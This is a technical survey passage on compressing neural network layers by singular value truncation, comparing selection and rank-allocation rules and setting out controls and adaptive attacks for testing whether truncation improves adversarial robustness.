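
The two studies of truncated updates are compatible. The language models had to choose between a few labels and could probably follow the instructions before fine-tuning, so a small part of the update may have been enough. CLIP had to distinguish 1,000 classes, and many of the details that help on ordinary ImageNet photographs also help on sketches or new photographs of the same objects. Relying on a shortcut, by contrast, causes errors when the test data change. Whether truncating an update improves robustness therefore depends on whether its minor components encode details that are still useful on the new data.

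## Choosing what to remove and testing the result

Truncating a layer by deleting the components with the smallest singular values leaves its worst-case gain unchanged. Choosing components based on the layer's inputs as well may delete the largest one and lower that gain. The result depends on which inputs were used, so any claim of better robustness needs to be tested on other inputs and against attacks designed for the truncated network.

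### A fixed share of the singular values

The simplest rule keeps the largest components until they account for a chosen share of a total. The total can be the sum of the singular values or the sum of their squares, often called the energy. For the 100 by 100 layer with singular values 10, 5 and ninety-eight 1s, the two totals give very different ranks:

| Share kept | Components kept, using the sum | Components kept, using the energy |
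|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 2 |
| 70% | 67 | 34 |
| 90% | 89 | 78 |

Neither share equals the share of parameters kept. Storing 67 components of this layer as two factors takes 13,400 numbers, more than the 10,000 in the original matrix. Asante and colleagues used the sum of the singular values, so their 70, 50 and 30 percent settings for LLaMA-2 are shares of that sum, not of the parameters.

The Marchenko-Pastur edge replaces the arbitrary share with an estimate of the noise, but it too depends only on the weights.

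### Weighting by the loss or by the inputs

Fisher information estimates how much each weight matters to the loss. It is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which is large if a small change to the weight would affect the loss considerably. Hsu and colleagues' method, FWSVD, adds up these values for each neuron, scales the neuron's weights accordingly, truncates the scaled matrix and reverses the scaling.

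Activation-weighted truncation looks instead for the low-rank matrix W′ that minimises ‖WX − W′X‖F, where the columns of X are inputs the layer actually receives. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, solve this problem as follows:

1. Run calibration text through the model (they used 256 samples from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles) and collect the layer's inputs X.
2. Find a matrix S such that SSᵀ = XXᵀ.
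3. Split WS, instead of W, into singular components.
4. Delete the components of WS with the smallest singular values.
5. Multiply the result by S⁻¹, so that the layer can take its usual inputs.

Multiplying the inputs by S⁻¹ whitens them, meaning that it makes them uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. The singular values of WS therefore reflect both the layer's gain and the size of its inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that deleting one component of WS changes the output on the calibration data by exactly its singular value. Deleting several changes it by the square root of the sum of their squared singular values, so deleting the components with the smallest singular values is optimal.

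An earlier method, ASVD, scales each input by its average absolute value but ignores correlations between inputs. As a result, deleting a smaller singular value can cause a larger error. In one example from Wang and colleagues, deleting a singular value of 0.1 caused an error of 1.1, while deleting one of 0.9 caused an error of 0.7.

The table compares these rules without retraining. The LLaMA-7B figures are perplexities after removing 20 percent of the parameters. The last column gives the ImageNet accuracy that Qin, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-Rank Prehab* for a ViT-B/16 vision transformer with 50 percent removed.

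| Rule | LLaMA-7B on WikiText-2 | LLaMA-7B on web text (C4) | ViT-B/16 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 5.68 | 7.34 | 81.1% |
| Singular value alone | 20,061 | 18,800 | 10.1% |
| Fisher weighting (FWSVD) | 1,727 | 1,511 | 32.6% |
| Input scaling (ASVD) | 11.14 | 15.93 | – |
| Whitening (SVD-LLM) | 7.94 | 15.84 | 58.4% |

Whitening is far better than ranking by singular value in both models. But its advantage over ASVD almost disappears on web text, which suggests that part of the gain is specific to the calibration text. Plain truncation harms larger models much less. After the same 20 percent cut, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 946 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, 54 for the 30-billion version and 11.3 for the 65-billion version.

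Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, combine the two kinds of weighting. They approximate the increase in loss by

‖G^½(W − W′)A^½‖F².

Here A is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x, and G is the same average for the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. If G is the identity matrix, every output direction counts equally and the formula reduces to activation-weighted truncation. If A is the identity too, it reduces to plain truncation. *Complete-SVD* (2026) found that using both input and gradient statistics worked better in Llama 2-7B than using either alone.

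The combined rule works well only if the estimates of A and G are good. An earlier version, GFWSVD, estimated them from at most a few hundred gradients, one for each passage or small batch. When Thoma and colleagues used it to remove 10 percent of the parameters in the compressed layers of Llama 3-8B, perplexity rose from 6.1 to 2,570. Their own version treats every token as a separate sample, which gives about 524,000 samples from 256 passages. Its perplexity was 8.5, compared with 10.1 for whitening alone. In the ViT-B/16 experiment, however, GFWSVD scored 60.5 percent, slightly better than whitening.

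### How input weighting can lower the worst-case gain

Suppose W has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its inputs have a root-mean-square size of 0.1 along the first direction and 10 along the second. The first direction contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the output, and the second contributes 1 × 10 = 10. Plain truncation to rank 1 deletes the second direction because it has the smaller singular value, whereas activation-weighted truncation deletes the first because it contributes less to the output.

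| | Full layer | Plain truncation | Activation-weighted truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output error on typical inputs | 0 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Worst-case gain | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square gain for random noise | 2.24 | 2.12 | 0.71 |

A perturbation of length 1 along the first direction changes the full layer's output by 3, which is ten times that direction's usual contribution. After activation-weighted truncation, the same perturbation doesn't change the layer's output.

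Activation-weighted truncation cannot raise a single layer's worst-case gain. Multiplying out steps 3 to 5 shows that the new layer computes the original output Wx and then projects it onto k output directions. This projection cannot lengthen a vector.

This guarantee no longer holds if the rule also weights the outputs. For example, a layer that copies two input numbers unchanged has a gain of 1. If the rule weights errors in the second output three times as heavily as errors in the first, truncation to rank 1 can raise the gain to 1.67 for suitably correlated inputs. In a residual block, even plain truncation can increase sensitivity, as an earlier example showed.

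A lower gain also doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy. The first direction contributes only 0.3 to the output, but if the correct class depends on that 0.3, deleting the direction makes the prediction wrong. Ranking by prediction change addresses this problem in the unembedding. Experiments on these compression methods measure perplexity and accuracy on ordinary inputs, so they don't show whether the lower gain protects against attacks.

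### When the inputs change

Suppose a distribution shift reverses the two spreads, so that inputs have a spread of 10 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. The full layer's output now has a spread of 30 along the first direction, but the activation-weighted version removes that direction and keeps only the 0.1 along the second. Plain truncation, which did badly before the shift, would have kept almost all of the output.

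Thoma and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They calibrated on WikiText-2 and kept 60 percent of the parameters in each compressed matrix of Llama 3-8B. Perplexity rose to 5.5 times the full model's on WikiText-2, 34 times on C4, and 54 times on the Penn Treebank, which includes newspaper text.

In *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026) compressed LLaMA-7B with several calibration sets and tested each version on several others. Performance consistently dropped when the calibration and test sets differed, most of all after calibration on specialised text such as mathematics problems. The largest components were important on every dataset, but the importance of the small ones varied widely. Some passages could be severely damaged even when average perplexity was low.

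Other evidence suggests that matching the calibration text to the task matters less for accuracy than for perplexity. *Complete-SVD* reports that each calibration set gave lower perplexity on its own kind of text, while accuracy on other tasks was similar. *Frequency Matters* (2026) found little or no correlation between the subject of the calibration data and accuracy on tasks in that subject. It even found that Chinese calibration text gave better results than Spanish text on a Spanish test. That study covers pruning and quantisation, though, so low-rank truncation may behave differently.

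Zhu and colleagues' remedy, PARSE, chooses components separately for each prompt. For each weight matrix, they trained a small selector on varied web text so that the compressed model would reproduce the full model's outputs. To save time, the model can reuse selections from similar prompts. PARSE raised average task accuracy by up to 10 percent with LLaMA-7B compressed to 60 percent of its size. It may help with unfamiliar inputs, but it also gives attackers a new target, since a change in wording could make the selector drop a component needed for that prompt.

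A simpler precaution is to include inputs from the expected shift in the calibration data. If half the inputs in the example come from before the shift and half from after it, each direction has a spread of 7.07, and the two directions contribute 21.2 and 7.07 to the output. Both contributions are now large, which is a sign that rank 1 is too low.

In *AA-SVD*, Sinha and Fleuret (2026) model a different kind of shift, caused by truncation itself. Once the early layers are compressed, later layers receive altered inputs X′ even when the text is the same. *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (2026) measured how the resulting error grows in Llama-3.2-3B. The squared error, relative to the size of the original signals, was close to 0.01 at layer 5 and 0.27 at the last layer.

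Sinha and Fleuret compared four quantities to minimise, with and without further training of each block to reproduce its original output. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for LLaMA-7B compressed to 60 percent of its size:

| Quantity to minimise | Without block training | With block training |
|---|---|---|
| W − W′ (weights only) | about 500,000 | 10.93 |
| WX − W′X (original inputs) | 13.11 | 8.35 |
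| WX′ − W′X′ (altered inputs) | 14.87 | 8.54 |
| WX − W′X′ (original outputs from altered inputs) | 12.19 | 8.52 |

Modelling the shift helped slightly before block training but not after it, so Sinha and Fleuret's final method uses the original inputs at this step. X′ also comes from the calibration text, so none of these versions prepares the model for a new kind of input.

The last row could also be useful in robustness research. Sinha and Fleuret's solution works for any two sets of inputs, so X could contain clean inputs and X′ noisy versions of them. The layer would then be fitted to produce its clean output from a noisy input. Adding perturbed inputs to X in the ordinary method would instead preserve the full layer's response to them, including any mistakes. In the two-direction example with the original spreads, noise with a spread of 1 in each direction would reduce the gains from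 3 and 1 to about 0.03 and 0.99, even before truncation. Sinha and Fleuret did not test this use.

### Dividing rank between layers

A compression target, such as removing 40 percent of the parameters, still leaves open how much to remove from each matrix. The simplest choice is to remove the same share everywhere. Other methods try to take more from matrices that tolerate truncation well:

- Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *SigmaScale*, truncate one matrix at a time to nine different sizes, measure perplexity each time, and search for the best combination. They have not verified how well their method copes with different calibration data.
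- Wang, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *SVD-LLM V2*, group matrices by type, calculate the smallest possible output error for each, and remove less from those with larger errors.
- Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, use gradients to predict how deleting each component would change the loss. Some predicted changes are negative. Their method deletes components across the whole model so that the running total of predicted changes stays close to zero.

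Thoma and colleagues estimate the damage from truncating each matrix as the product of three terms. The first is the share of energy deleted from the weighted matrix. The second adjusts this share according to the measured change in the model's predictions when only that matrix is truncated. The third gives extra weight to early layers, because their errors pass through the rest of the network. An optimiser then chooses the ranks with the lowest total estimated damage for the available number of parameters.

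Adding the terms one by one shows how much each contributes. These are WikiText-2 perplexities with 60 percent of the parameters kept:

| Basis for dividing rank | Llama 3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same share everywhere | 33.97 | 18.00 |
| Energy only | 65.70 | 32.57 |
| Energy and measured prediction change | 27.56 | 15.58 |
| All three terms | 16.08 | 15.07 |

Dividing rank by energy alone worked much worse than giving every matrix an equal share, because losing the same percentage of energy can do far more damage in one matrix than in another. The full method also helped on unfamiliar text, lowering Llama's perplexity on C4 from 325 with equal shares to 64, though the uncompressed model scored 9.5.

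All these rules aim to preserve performance on ordinary inputs, and LASER's search also used unperturbed questions. The same search procedures could select for robustness if they measured accuracy on perturbed inputs. This would use information about the attack to choose the network, so a fair comparison would also use that information for the full network, for example through adversarial training.

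### Controls for a fair test

The following controls would make it possible to tell whether truncation itself improves robustness:

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Test many ranks, from full to very low | One favourable rank shows a general benefit |
| Choose the rank on data separate from the test set | A lucky score is a real gain |
| Delete the same number of components at random | Small components were harmful, when deleting any components would have helped |
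| Test an untruncated smaller model | Truncation made the model robust, when any model of that size would do as well |
| Attack the truncated network itself | The network is robust, when attacks made for another network simply transfer badly |
| Report clean and robust accuracy | A smaller accuracy drop is an improvement, when both accuracies fell |
| Repeat with several training seeds | An accident of one trained network is an effect of truncation |

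Activation-weighted truncation needs three separate sets of data: one to calculate the weighting, one to choose the rank and one for the final test. Suppose 20 ranks all have a true robust accuracy of 50 percent and we test each on 1,000 images. Chance variation has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best of 20 independent scores would be about 3 points too high on average. Scores on the same images are not independent, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

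Random truncation should include many draws. Deleting 10 of the earlier layer's 100 components at random has a 10 percent chance of removing the largest one, which would halve the worst-case gain. Random deletion may also reduce clean accuracy more than deleting the smallest components does, so it is worth comparing versions with similar clean accuracy as well as equal rank. Xu used random truncation as a control when truncating the unembedding.

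The smaller model should have about as many parameters as the truncated one and be able to do the task. Asante and colleagues included the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 alongside their compressed 13-billion-parameter models. They found that larger uncompressed models generally lost more accuracy under attack than smaller ones, so a smaller drop after compression could partly be due to size. But the 7-billion-parameter base model could barely do one of the tasks, so it was a poor control for that task.

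Repeating the truncation on the same network gives the same result each time, so the seeds must come from separate training runs, with the full and truncated versions of each network compared directly. For a large language model that is too expensive to train several times, testing different model families and calibration samples is a weaker substitute.

The evidence that truncation improves robustness would be convincing if the truncated network had higher robust accuracy than the full network, the randomly truncated networks and the smaller model at several neighbouring ranks, and if the differences exceeded the variation between training runs. The gain would then have to be weighed against the clean accuracy lost.

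### Adaptive attacks and misleading gradients

An adaptive attack is designed for the network being tested, including any defence it contains. Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they can fail if the gradient is missing or misleading.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on misleading gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training did not depend on misleading gradients, and it kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that changed each pixel by at most about 8/255.

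They describe three causes and a way around each:

| Problem | Cause | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding has no useful gradient | Run the real network forwards, but use a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient |
| Random gradients | The network or its input changes randomly on each run | Average the gradient over many random runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence repeats a calculation many times | Rewrite the problem so that the gradient need not pass through the repeated calculation |

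Ordinary truncation causes none of these problems, because it replaces one fixed matrix with another and an attacker can calculate the gradient as usual. The risk is greater when a method adds other steps. For example, storing the low-rank factors with fewer bits may add rounding to the calculation, and choosing a random rank for each input would make the gradient random.

PARSE either includes or excludes each component, and this all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient. To train the selector, Zhu and colleagues used the actual choice when running the model and a smooth substitute when calculating gradients. An attacker could do the same, which is a special case of the attack on shattered gradients.

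Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of misleading gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations that a gradient-based attack misses.
- Raising the limit on the perturbation does not make the attack more successful.

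Gradients can be unsound even when none of these signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case. They are mainly concerned with defences that inject random noise into a network.

A tester should run several kinds of attack on the truncated network, including one that does not use gradients, and count an input as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. The attacks should also include perturbations found on the full network, which take little compute to reuse. If these succeed where the new attacks fail, the new attacks need to be strengthened.

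Testing language models requires a different kind of search because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount. For each truncated model, a tester could rerun the methods, such as TextFooler, that produced the AdvGLUE++ texts, then check that the new wording leaves the correct answer unchanged.
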